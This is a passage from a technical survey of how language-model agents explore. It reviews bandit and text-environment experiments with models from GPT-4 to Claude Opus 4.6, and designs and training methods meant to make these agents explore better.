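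The drawback is that the exploration rate is fixed in advance. For the lock with 720 codes and a display button, with two steps per episode and η = 1, the formula sets the rate at 14% over 1,000 episodes. The agent therefore explores for about 140 episodes, although a single press of the button reveals the code. For runs of up to 15 episodes, the formula gives a rate above 100%, so the agent would never use what it had learned.

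The theorem also assumes a good exploration policy, and finding one may be the hardest part of the problem. In the corridor with 20 doors, an agent that presses buttons at random reaches the last door about once in 524,000 episodes. Two corridors that differ only at that door are almost impossible for it to tell apart, so η is around 2 in a million and the bound is some 700 times larger than with η = 1.

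Like RAFA's relaxed theorem, the version for imperfect pretraining has an extra term proportional to T. It is H² · T times the combined error of the Planner and the Reporter. He and colleagues describe the regret as sublinear when this error is small, but it is sublinear only if the error is zero or shrinks as T grows. In episodes of 20 steps, keeping the extra loss below 1 per episode requires a combined error below 0.0025. That error is the model's average error on its training data multiplied by a factor for how poorly those data cover the prompts the agent produces. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent produces prompts that no training set is likely to cover well.

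## Do language models explore well when left to themselves?

The theorems in the previous section don't show whether a language model explores well on its own. In 2024, leading models usually failed to explore well even in a five-armed bandit. The strongest models from late 2025 and early 2026 search small simulated worlds thoroughly, but they are still poor at choosing the action they would learn the most from.

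### GPT-4 and the five-armed bandit

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the bandit used in earlier sections, where one arm pays out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Each run lasted 100 pulls. Before each pull, the model received a description of the problem and the history so far, then chose an arm.

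The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs:

- The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The prompt either hinted that the model should balance exploring and exploiting, or gave no hint.
- The history was either a full list of pulls or a summary with each arm's count and average reward.
- The model had to give either one arm or a probability for each arm.
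- It either answered at once or reasoned first.

Queries were expensive, so each GPT-4 setup had only ten runs, too few to judge it reliably by its rewards. On a scale from 0 (always pulling a poor arm) to 1 (always pulling the best one), GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a median reward of 0.63, while UCB had 0.55. Yet GPT-4 never pulled the best arm in the last 50 pulls in half of its runs, compared with 2% of runs for UCB.

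Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the term *suffix failure* for a run in which the agent permanently abandons the best arm and so can't discover its mistake. More than 60% of the 500-pull runs ended this way, and GPT-4's average reward fell well below UCB's. Researchers still measure suffix failures, for example in *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tests a way to improve exploration without retraining the model.

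Some prompts caused the opposite problem. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each arm, it had no suffix failures, but it kept spreading its pulls too evenly and never acted on the evidence it collected. Even the arm it used least got eight to ten pulls out of 100, compared with fewer than four under UCB.

Only GPT-4 prompted with a hint to explore, a summarised history and a firm instruction to reason first avoided both problems. It had no suffix failures in ten runs and a 3% failure rate in 40 longer runs of 200 pulls. With the full list of pulls instead of the summary, the rate was 12%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary is essential, which matters because nobody may know how to write a good summary for a more complex task. But these rates amount to about one run and five runs out of 40, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in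 five. The version with the summary also got less reward over the 200 pulls (0.54 against 0.65), because the runs were too short for the benefits of its extra exploration to outweigh the reward it lost by exploring.

The main finding doesn't depend on that comparison. GPT-4 failed with nine of the ten prompts in the main test, and the other two models did worse.

### Bandit tests since then

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, all already old by then, on bandits with two, three and five arms. A small change in the prompt's wording had a large effect. Models told to maximize reward "by finding out which arm" was best had lower regret than models told to do so by pulling the best arm. Models given the second prompt often settled on a poor arm early. With two arms, GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and Thompson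 sampling when the payout probabilities differed by 0.4 or more, but not when they differed by 0.2.

A more recent test suggests that language models have become better at basic exploration, at least when the problem is easy. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and reported regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the arms had random names such as "f4tjo5", Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB. The open models Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.16 and 0.29.

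This test is much easier than the one GPT-4 failed. The rewards in the main comparison had no noise, so one pull of each arm was enough to find the best. An agent that tries each arm once and then keeps to the best one scores exactly 0.15 in a run of ten pulls, so matching UCB here requires little more than trying each arm once.

The names of the arms affected regret much more. When the best arm was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", Qwen3-32B had no regret because it chose the right arm from the start. When Austin and colleagues swapped the two names, its regret rose to 0.79. Gemini's rose only to 0.27, but it reached 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task where the item names suggested the wrong choice. LLM agents treat names as evidence, which is sensible in most real settings, but several of these models hardly checked whether the names were accurate.

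The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves the problem unchanged, because the gaps between the arms stay the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that a model's response to a reward depends on the scale it learned from its training data, so that it treats 25 as acceptable but tries something else after −25.

LLM agents also still commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an LLM agent had to delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, agents typically chose one partner within the first few rounds and kept it to the end. In many runs, they chose the worse partner. UCB tried both partners and then mostly used the better one.

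### Searching an unfamiliar world

In most environments, unlike in a bandit, the agent can't see all its options from the start and has to find them. Sasso and colleagues also hid a reward in one cell of a five-by-five grid, where the agent could see only its own coordinates. The models kept returning to cells they had already visited, even when the prompt told them to use their record of past locations to find unexplored ones.

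Newer models do much better at this kind of search. *Look Before You Leap* measures it by giving the agent no task except to find out as much as it can about a text environment in up to 100 steps. The researchers list checkpoints in advance, such as places the agent can reach, important objects and things it can do with them, and score the agent by the percentage it discovers. They used the household simulator ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and a game of crafting items from hidden recipes.

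To find out whether the exploration was useful, they also had each model summarise what it had learned. They then gave the summary to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same environment.

| Explorer | Checkpoints found | Average steps used | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 86 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 62 | −1.7 |
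| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 43 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | 31 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 50 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | 9 | −1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything, while GPT-4.1 stopped with almost two thirds of its steps unused. Notes from the weaker explorers made Qwen3-4B slightly worse at its tasks, so exploring a little can be worse than not exploring at all if the agent relies on incomplete information.

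The two trained models had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate from 24.9% to 68.4%. But when the trained model had no task, it stopped after nine steps on average and found little more than half as many checkpoints as it had before training.

Coverage is a limited measure because it weights every checkpoint on the researchers' list equally, however useful, and doesn't penalize wasted steps within the budget.

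Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, looked for wasted steps directly. Their agents moved around a grid and could detect a subtask only by entering its cell. Some subtasks could be completed only after others, and all had meaningless names so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. An action counted as an error if no reasonable strategy would include it, such as moving away from every useful destination or circling through known cells. It counted as an exploration error if the agent had nothing left to do except search.

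Among 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95% of the variation in success rates, while exploitation errors explained less than 1%. This is partly due to the task's design, because an agent can't complete a subtask it never finds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every map within the step limit, which is more informative than the correlation.

Even these two differed, with Gemini continuing to explore more than Claude in the second half of a run. In one example, Claude had two equally short routes to a known destination and took the one through cells it had already seen, although the other would have shown it new cells. This did no harm on a map Claude could solve anyway, but missing such information could hurt its performance in a larger world with fewer steps to spare.

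### Choosing what to test

With 100 steps in a small house, an agent can find almost everything by opening every drawer. With fewer steps, it has to choose the actions that will give it the most information.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates exploring from interpreting the results. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The presses themselves earn nothing, and in some rounds the game blocks up to three of the buttons.

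If the first press comes up red, the probability that this button is the biased one rises from 25% to 37.5%. If it comes up green, the probability falls to about 6%. The best strategy is always to press the available button that is currently most likely to be biased. A player who does this and interprets the results perfectly names the right button in 67.8% of games.

The researchers then calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the right button from the results of each player's presses. If this figure is below 67.8%, the player chose poor presses. If the player found the right button less often than the perfect reasoner, it misread the evidence.

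Human players were right in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people when they reasoned at length, but every model chose which buttons to press less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from misread evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, much like the GPT-4 setups that spread their pulls evenly.

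The 50 human players played at a live competition, which may have attracted people who enjoy such games. Most of the models date from 2025.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on choosing which laboratory experiments to run. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In one of the seven datasets, a chemical reaction had 1,728 possible combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature, and the model could test only 50, in ten batches of five. The result of each test came from a table of completed experiments.

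No setup reached an average score of 1 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method for each dataset scores 1. The models beat that method on two datasets, one of small self-assembling peptides and one of molecules called non-fullerene acceptors. Chemical knowledge helped unreliably. On average, it helped about as much as one batch of experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to two and a half batches.

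The models' reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but this was a poor guide to the experiments they chose. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured exploration. The ratings had essentially no correlation with how unusual the chosen experiments were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and only a weak one with how much new ground they covered.

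The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the uncertainty of each possible experiment's result. The language models were less likely to choose uncertain experiments than any of the statistical methods that predict results, including one that ignores uncertainty and always picks the highest prediction. That alone doesn't prove they were making a mistake, because the statistical model contains less chemical knowledge and may assign high uncertainty to a solvent that a chemist would rule out immediately. But Akke and colleagues found that the language models tended to stay close to earlier experiments however much chemical information the prompt contained, even when the chemistry was replaced with unrelated items such as car models and trees.

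When the models had a tool that reported these predictions and uncertainties, their choices moved about halfway towards those of the methods that seek out uncertainty. The models' stated intentions also began to match what they did. But the tool did not reliably improve the final results.

### Why do models stop exploring?

Greedy choice, meaning always pulling the arm with the best average so far, doesn't explain GPT-4's behaviour well. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 pulled that arm only 52% of the time, compared with 76% for UCB, yet it still abandoned the best arm in half of its runs. It tended to stay with one arm for long stretches whether or not that arm was ahead.

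Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to test for greedy choices more directly by showing agents a history of 30 pulls and asking for one more. The results depended heavily on how the first 30 were chosen. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random pulls, but only 9% of the time after its own. With two of the four prompts, GPT-3.5's choices fell within the range of the standard algorithms even though both prompts led to failure over a full run, so testing single decisions can miss a failure to explore.

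Newer models don't seem to lack the intention to explore, either. Sasso and colleagues improved older models' exploration by asking for it, but when Akke and colleagues added such an instruction, none of their measures of exploration changed. Asking an agent to explore helps less if it is already trying to but looks in the wrong places.

Another explanation is that models handle long histories badly. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests this. In one task, the agent searches a tree of hidden rewards and can look only at points next to those it has already seen. Some branches start with high rewards and then level off, while the best ones start low and keep rising. With 48 looks, GPT-5 found a reward worth 63% of the maximum on average. A simple rule that picks points at random, with a preference for those next to high rewards, found 96%.

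The researchers then split the 48 looks into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result, which raised GPT-5's score to 94%. A single run could have included the same 48 looks, so splitting can't help an agent that already makes the best use of its history. Evidently, GPT-5 didn't. The gains were much smaller on the other two tasks, and GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about current models at full strength. Splitting shortens the history, but it also gives the agent four first guesses instead of one, so either change could have raised the score.

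JafariRaviz and colleagues also replaced the history with periodic summaries, which nearly doubled the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at finding the highest point of a hidden curve. However, the summaries listed the parts of the curve that the model hadn't yet explored, so it had less to work out for itself about where to look. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the length of the history was the problem.

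The most direct test on recent models comes from the biochemistry study, in which Akke and colleagues removed past results from the prompt so that the model could learn from them only through the statistical tool. Its choices then became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling, and its actions matched its stated intentions more closely. They conclude that models are "context-sticky", meaning that they stay close to whatever examples are in the prompt. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a model that can access the options only through a tool that can rank them by uncertainty is likely to pick more uncertain ones, whatever its own tendencies. The final results varied too much across the seven datasets to show whether the change helped.

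Models may also estimate their own uncertainty poorly. A tool that supplied the missing estimates closed only about half of the gap, which suggests that this isn't the whole problem. Guiomar and colleagues' game suggests the same. Choosing the best button to press and giving the best final answer both require working out which button is most likely to be biased. A model that answers well but presses badly can therefore estimate the probabilities, but it either doesn't infer that they should guide its presses or doesn't act on them.

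Training on single tasks is the best-established cause of poor exploration, but it has been established only for small models. *Look Before You Leap* trained the same model twice with the same method, once with rewards only for completing tasks and once with some of the rewards for finding checkpoints. In its failed attempts, the model rewarded only for completing tasks repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. The model also rewarded for checkpoints repeated actions 25% of the time, recovered from 20% of its errors, and completed more tasks.

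Imitating experts can have a similar effect. *Align While Search* (2025) reports on an agent that learned from expert demonstrations to find objects in a house. In houses with a similar layout but the objects in new places, it repeated room sequences from its training in 84.5% of searches. Frontier models train on far more varied tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's thorough exploration suggests that a model with strong task skills can also explore well.

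### What a bandit leaves out

Bandits are useful because researchers can calculate regret exactly, compare a model with a nearly optimal algorithm and repeat a run as often as their budget allows. They also remove most other sources of difficulty, so if a model permanently abandons the best of five arms, the cause can't be trouble with navigation or a confusing website.

Success in a bandit is harder to interpret. Textbooks often describe bandit algorithms, so a model may recognise the problem and recall the standard answer. An agent that can run code could also implement UCB in a few lines. Neither approach would help much on a task where nobody has listed the options or told the agent that it needs to explore.

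Failures on longer tasks still often involve poor exploration. *OdysseyArena* (2026) introduces a benchmark of long tasks with hidden rules and examines 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38, the model settled on a mediocre strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it found the relevant evidence but later failed to use it, and in 13 it kept repeating actions that the environment had already rejected. Many attempts had more than one of these problems, and the classification relied on the researchers' judgment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also found that gaps in agents' knowledge of an environment came more from what they had never explored than from what they couldn't retrieve from memory. It suggests that developers usually reward agents for finishing a task in few interactions, which gives the agents no reason to learn anything else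 about the environment.

Real tasks also require an agent to notice when it has found something important. In a bandit, this is easy because every observation is a reward. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions in the environments of realistic software tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

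Engländer and colleagues call this a lack of curiosity, but it could also be caution. An agent may suspect a trap, or its developers may have trained it not to cheat, in which case it is right to ignore an answer key. An experiment that offered unexpected but clearly legitimate help, such as a faster tool for the same job, would better separate the two explanations.

Finally, an agent in a real environment often doesn't know what its actions do. Chen et al. (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, identify unpredictable dynamics as a major obstacle in complex environments. On WebArena tasks that involve several websites, their agent's success rate rose from 2% to 23% when it learned beforehand how the sites responded to its actions. Bandit problems can't test this kind of learning because their state never changes.

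## Which designs and training methods make LLM agents explore better?

Designers can try to improve an LLM agent's exploration by having LLMs carry out the steps of a proven algorithm, supporting the model's own choices while it acts, or training the model to decide better. Each approach has beaten unaided models in experiments, but most of those models are small or date from 2024. The newest models search unfamiliar environments far better on their own, so it is uncertain how much help a frontier agent still needs.

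### Posterior sampling with three language models

In its ordinary form, posterior sampling stores its beliefs as numbers and needs a list of states and actions, so it can't work directly on a task described in words. Arumugam and Griffiths kept the algorithm but stored the beliefs as text. They divided the work among three LLMs:

- The *sampler* reads the current beliefs and writes one plausible hypothesis about the environment.
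- The *planner* reads that hypothesis and the current state, and picks the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
- The *updater* reads the finished episode and rewrites the beliefs, including how uncertain they are.

The designer writes the initial beliefs. For the combination lock, the initial belief is that all codes of three different digits are equally likely. The sampler then only has to write a code, because the code determines everything else about the lock. For a bandit, the designer describes each arm as "Beta(1, 1)", the standard notation for a payout probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This description was enough to make the updater keep a count of each arm's results. None of the three models' prompts includes an instruction to explore.

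Arumugam and Griffiths first tested the agent on the five-armed bandit over 100 pulls, with GPT-4o in every role. They ran 20 trials at each of four sampler temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, which they ran 1,000 times. At temperatures of 1 and below, it often acted greedily, and they expect its regret to grow linearly in a longer run.

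The sampler's temperature matters because Thompson sampling needs random draws, and a language model tends to output the most likely values. A sampler that always did so would never pick an arm with a worse record, as Thompson sampling sometimes does. A higher temperature restores some randomness, but not necessarily the right amount. The best of four settings also tends to look better than it is, and Arumugam and Griffiths warn that 20 trials are too few for sweeping claims.

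RiverSwim is harder because the agent has to plan several steps ahead. To save money, the experiment used a river of three states rather than six, with six steps per episode and 40 trials. With GPT-4o, regret grew almost linearly. The planner misread probabilities and often chose badly even when the sampled river was close to the real one. In rare cases the updater dropped a transition from the beliefs, and the agent stopped learning if the route upstream depended on that transition. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, regret was sublinear and about as low as that of ordinary posterior sampling.

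The same upgrade hardly helped Reflexion, which stopped trying to swim upstream after a few failures and settled for the reward of 0.005. Another agent, which kept all its past episodes in the prompt, found the best policy and stayed with it in just over a quarter of trials with GPT-4o, and did worse with o1-mini.

Posterior sampling with o1-mini did not repeat this success when the river had one more state. With four states and 20 steps per episode, its regret was linear again. The beliefs still allowed for transitions that don't exist, with invented rewards, and the planner undervalued the long swim upstream. A short program can keep exact counts and calculate the best plan, so it is the better choice for any task that fits in a table.

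The text version of posterior sampling is more useful for puzzles posed in words. Arumugam and Griffiths ran 20 trials of the lock, with eight attempts each, and 40 of Wordle, with six attempts each to find a word of five different letters. With GPT-4o, their agent had lower regret on both than any other LLM agent they tested. Reflexion's early notes contained advice to try untested digits but no plan for choosing them. Using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent, but the best of the other agents with R1 still did not outperform posterior sampling with the weaker GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin.

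On the lock, the agent used more tokens than the other agents because GPT-4o tended to list every remaining code. Even at equal token counts, the agent had lower regret.

The initial beliefs can also be wrong. In a simulated customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's problem by asking questions or suggesting fixes. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the real one. Posterior sampling cannot recover from this because it never draws a hypothesis that the initial beliefs rule out. Still, no other method tested did significantly better over 20 trials.

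Arumugam and Griffiths then made sure that the list included the true solution, let GPT-4o assign its probability, and found that their agent beat the others by a wide margin. This second comparison favours their agent because the others received no list, and nobody could guarantee such a list for a real customer.

### Letting the agent make a test that can't succeed

Posterior sampling only tries answers that might be correct. In Wordle, an agent that knows three of the five letters keeps playing them, so each new word tests only two more. Arumugam and Griffiths therefore also built an agent for information-directed sampling, which weighs each action's expected regret against the information it would provide. This agent keeps the updater but replaces the sampler and planner. One LLM estimates the regret of each action and another estimates the information. Ordinary code then finds the choice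 with the best ratio of regret to information.

The agent was tested on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms always pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing. The eleventh pays 1/(2n), where n is the number of the winning arm, so a single pull identifies the winner. For example, a payout of 0.125 means that arm 4 wins. In all ten trials, the agent pulled the eleventh arm first and the winning arm from then on. A perfect version of this strategy has an average regret of 0.85. Posterior sampling never pulls the eleventh arm. It tries the others one by one and has an average regret of 4.5.

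The new agent also beat posterior sampling on the lock, because it could test new digits without repeating the ones it already knew. But it needs more computation. With ten digits to choose from, each digit it enters can require 20 estimates, or 60 for a full attempt. Like the original method, it looks only one step ahead, which doesn't hurt its performance on the lock because feedback is immediate.

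Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this approach in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*. Their *agent template* is a graph whose nodes are LLMs or tools and whose arrows show where each output goes next. The graph contains no loops, so anything the agent must remember, such as a count of visits, has to be included in the output and passed back with the next input. They argue that designers can take these graphs from published algorithms, which saves a long search and makes agents easier to interpret. They support this with a survey of existing agents, not a controlled comparison.

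### Widening the model's choices

*DORA Explorer* lets the model choose the action but changes how it chooses. Raising the temperature, the usual way to get more varied behaviour, varies the model's words rather than its actions. The model may phrase the same action differently or produce a command that the game can't parse.

At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 candidate actions at once, and the software removes any that the agent has already tried after the same observation. Each remaining candidate gets a score based on the probabilities that the model gives to the words in it:

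score = 0.8 × (average log-probability) − 0.2 × (variance of the log-probabilities)

The software first rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The variance term lowers the score of actions containing a word that the model rates as unlikely in context, since such actions are often malformed. The software then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If two candidates score 0.8 and 0.4, the first is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as the second when λ is 1, and 55 times as likely when λ is 10. The model chooses λ, except in bandit problems, where λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run.

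The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on the five-armed bandit over 500 pulls, with 20 runs per method. They ran the standard algorithms 1,000 times each.

| Method | Cumulative regret | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |
| Llama at temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
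| Llama at temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama at temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |

At its usual settings, Llama did no better than choosing arms at random, which would give a regret of 80. DORA removed most of Llama's regret, but a fixed temperature of 1.5 removed nearly as much.

The main test compared DORA with five kinds of prompt, including ReAct and an instruction to explore. It used TALES, a collection of text games that gives models little task-specific help. The table shows the percentage of the maximum score that models reached with the best of those five prompts, then with DORA.

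| Game family | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 22B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 31.4 → 45.4 | 43.1 → 50.2 | 62.3 → 74.3 | 67.0 → 71.1 |
| TextWorldExpress | 48.9 → 51.2 | 60.4 → 52.9 | 42.5 → 43.1 | 83.9 → 85.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 13.5 → 19.0 | 15.9 → 16.9 | 26.7 → 32.4 | 54.4 → 63.4 |
| ALFWorld | 2.8 → 2.8 | 0 → 2.8 | 0 → 2.8 | 16.7 → 16.7 |
| Jericho | 1.9 → 1.4 | 2.9 → 2.2 | 3.4 → 2.9 | 5.6 → 5.2 |

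DORA helped consistently in TextWorld and ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, a 2.8% success rate is one success in 36 attempts. Jericho's long adventure games were too hard for these models under any method, and DORA was slightly behind the best prompt with all four models.

Much of DORA's benefit probably comes from avoiding loops. In TextWorld, Llama 3.1 8B repeated the same action after the same observation 656 times with ReAct and 185 times with DORA. It escaped from 2.1% of these loops within three steps with ReAct and 19.5% with DORA. DORA's rule against repeated actions could be a handicap in an environment like RiverSwim, where the right action usually fails and the agent has to try it again.

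The scoring matters too, because Llama did worse than with no method at all when the software picked among the candidates at random. But the score favours actions to which the model already assigns high probability and doesn't measure what an action would reveal. DORA therefore makes an agent try more things without making it better at choosing informative tests. It also needs word probabilities, which most closed models don't provide.

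### Telling the agent how uncertain it is

An agent also has to know when to stop testing. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a separate component estimates the relevant probabilities. The agent receives these estimates in its prompt, along with the cost of each test, and decides whether to keep testing.

The simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the final reward by γ. The best rule is to commit if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.9, the best strategy starts with a check and earns 0.86 on average, compared with 0.6 for committing at once. If γ is 0.5, an agent that checks first earns at most 0.45 on average, so it should commit immediately.

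On 100 such problems, the small open model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy 23% of the time without the probabilities and 94% of the time with them. The 23% partly reflects missing information, since nobody can apply the rule without knowing the probabilities. The 94% is better compared with the 20% that the same model achieved when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason before answering. Qwen3-8B can evidently weigh the value of a test against its cost when it has the probabilities and can reason first.

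In real tasks, an agent isn't told how likely its answer is to be right. Ding and colleagues tested a question-answering task in which the agent could answer from memory or take a penalty to look something up first. They asked the model how confident it was and adjusted its stated confidence with a curve fitted to its past accuracy. This reduced the average error in its confidence from 0.618 to 0.029. The agent's reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, but its decisions to look something up depended more on the size of the penalty.

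In Ding and colleagues' third task, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test one property of the format at a time or just try running its code. The file's name hinted at the format, and a tiny separate model learned to estimate format probabilities from the name. Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on this task by reinforcement learning, with and without those probabilities. Without them, the trained agent always ran a test before trying its code, even when testing carried the larger penalty. With them, it adapted to the penalties, and its reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259.

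The gains on these two tasks are small, and both tasks are short and allow few kinds of tests. Still, the results show that reinforcement learning can train an agent to explore the same way every time, even when the right amount of exploration varies from case to case.

### Training the model to decide better

*Decision-pretrained transformers* can learn to explore without being explicitly trained to do so. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on many different tasks. Each training example contains a record of interactions with one task and a current state. The network is trained to predict the best action in that state. The trainers know the best action because they made the task.

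This is a form of posterior sampling. Suppose that 1,000 training bandits produced exactly the record now in the prompt, and that arm 2 was the best in 300 of them. The most accurate prediction then gives arm 2 a 30% chance of being the best, which is also its posterior probability. If the agent picks its next arm at random according to these predictions, it is doing Thompson sampling. It explores while it has little data and the predictions are spread out, and it settles on one arm as data accumulate.

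Lee and colleagues use this link to prove regret guarantees. They also prove that the network can learn faster than the algorithms that collected its training data, because it learns from the best action rather than the one the algorithm took. However, like He and colleagues' Planner, the network imitates experts who already know the task, so it overlooks actions that only reveal information, as posterior sampling does.

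In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) teach an LLM to imitate how the UCB algorithm learns, instead of teaching it the right answer. They run UCB on a set of bandits and record every choice, including the exploratory ones. The LLM then either sees some of these runs in its prompt or is trained to predict UCB's next choice. According to *DORA Explorer*, training improved the LLM more than examples in the prompt did. This method, called algorithm distillation, doesn't require knowing the best arm, but it does need tasks on which the original algorithm can run.

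The model can also learn from its own attempts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) apply reinforcement learning to the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In bandits, contextual bandits and tic-tac-toe, this training increased exploration and narrowed the *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model fails to act on what it knows.

By contrast, the small models in the previous section explored less after reinforcement learning on household tasks. The difference may come from how the tasks give rewards. An agent that explores too little in a bandit loses reward in the same run, whereas an agent in a household task gets no reward for finding out anything beyond what the task requires.

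### Using regret itself as the training signal

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, study a harsher problem, in which an opponent may change the losses from round to round. No policy can be optimal from the start in such a world, so they compare the agent with the best single choice in hindsight:

Regret = (agent's total loss) − (total loss of the best fixed action)

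In most of these experiments, the agent sees after each round the loss that every action would have produced. It therefore doesn't need to explore, and the results show how well it adapts to the feedback it is given.

GPT-4's regret grew sublinearly in most of these tests, but average regret per round can still fall slowly when total regret is sublinear. Over 500 rounds with random losses, the regret of the newer GPT-4o grew roughly like T^0.85, and that of a standard algorithm like T^0.6. If those rates continued, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its average regret per round, and the standard algorithm about six times as many.

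GPT-4's regret showed no clear sign of levelling off against an opponent that reacted to it. In each round, the opponent assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions GPT-4 was more likely to choose, and 0 to the other. Always choosing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5 per round on average. A model can only be sure of matching that by staying unpredictable, since choosing 50–50 loses 5 per round on average. If it instead gives one action a 70% probability each round, it loses 7 on average, and its regret grows by at least 2 per round.

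Summaries of past results helped GPT-4 in the ordinary bandit but made it worse on one of the sequences that followed a regular pattern. The pattern was visible in the full record but not in the totals.

Park, Liu and colleagues propose training a network directly on its regret. They generate many sequences of losses, run the network on each one, and adjust its weights to reduce the average of some function of its regret, such as the square. This method doesn't need labels for the right action. Small transformers trained this way had sublinear regret in the cases where GPT-4 had failed.

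Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to full language models in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*. Their model generates many runs, trains on those with the lowest regret, and repeats the process. The chosen runs include the model's own reasoning, so it learns from explanations in ordinary language and doesn't have to copy a known algorithm. The researchers report improvements in open models and in GPT-4o mini.

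Selecting runs by regret can also reward luck. In the five-armed bandit, an agent that picks one arm at random and never changes has no regret in a fifth of its runs, so those runs rank above any in which the agent explored. If the best arm varies between runs, the model can't learn to favour one arm, but it could still learn to commit too early.

A refinement called *swap regret* measures how much lower the agent's loss would have been if it had replaced one of its actions with another every time it chose that action. Suppose an agent chose A in 50 rounds in which A and B each had a loss of 1 and C had a loss of 0. It then chose B in 50 rounds in which B had a loss of 0 and A and C each had a loss of 1. Its total loss is 50, and no fixed action would have done better, so its ordinary regret is 0. But replacing A with C every time would have reduced its loss to 0, so its swap regret is 50.

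Park and Ozdaglar (2026) use swap regret as a training objective in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*. Swap regret matters mainly when several agents interact. If every player's swap regret grows sublinearly, average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could gain from any rule of the form "whenever I would play A, play C instead".

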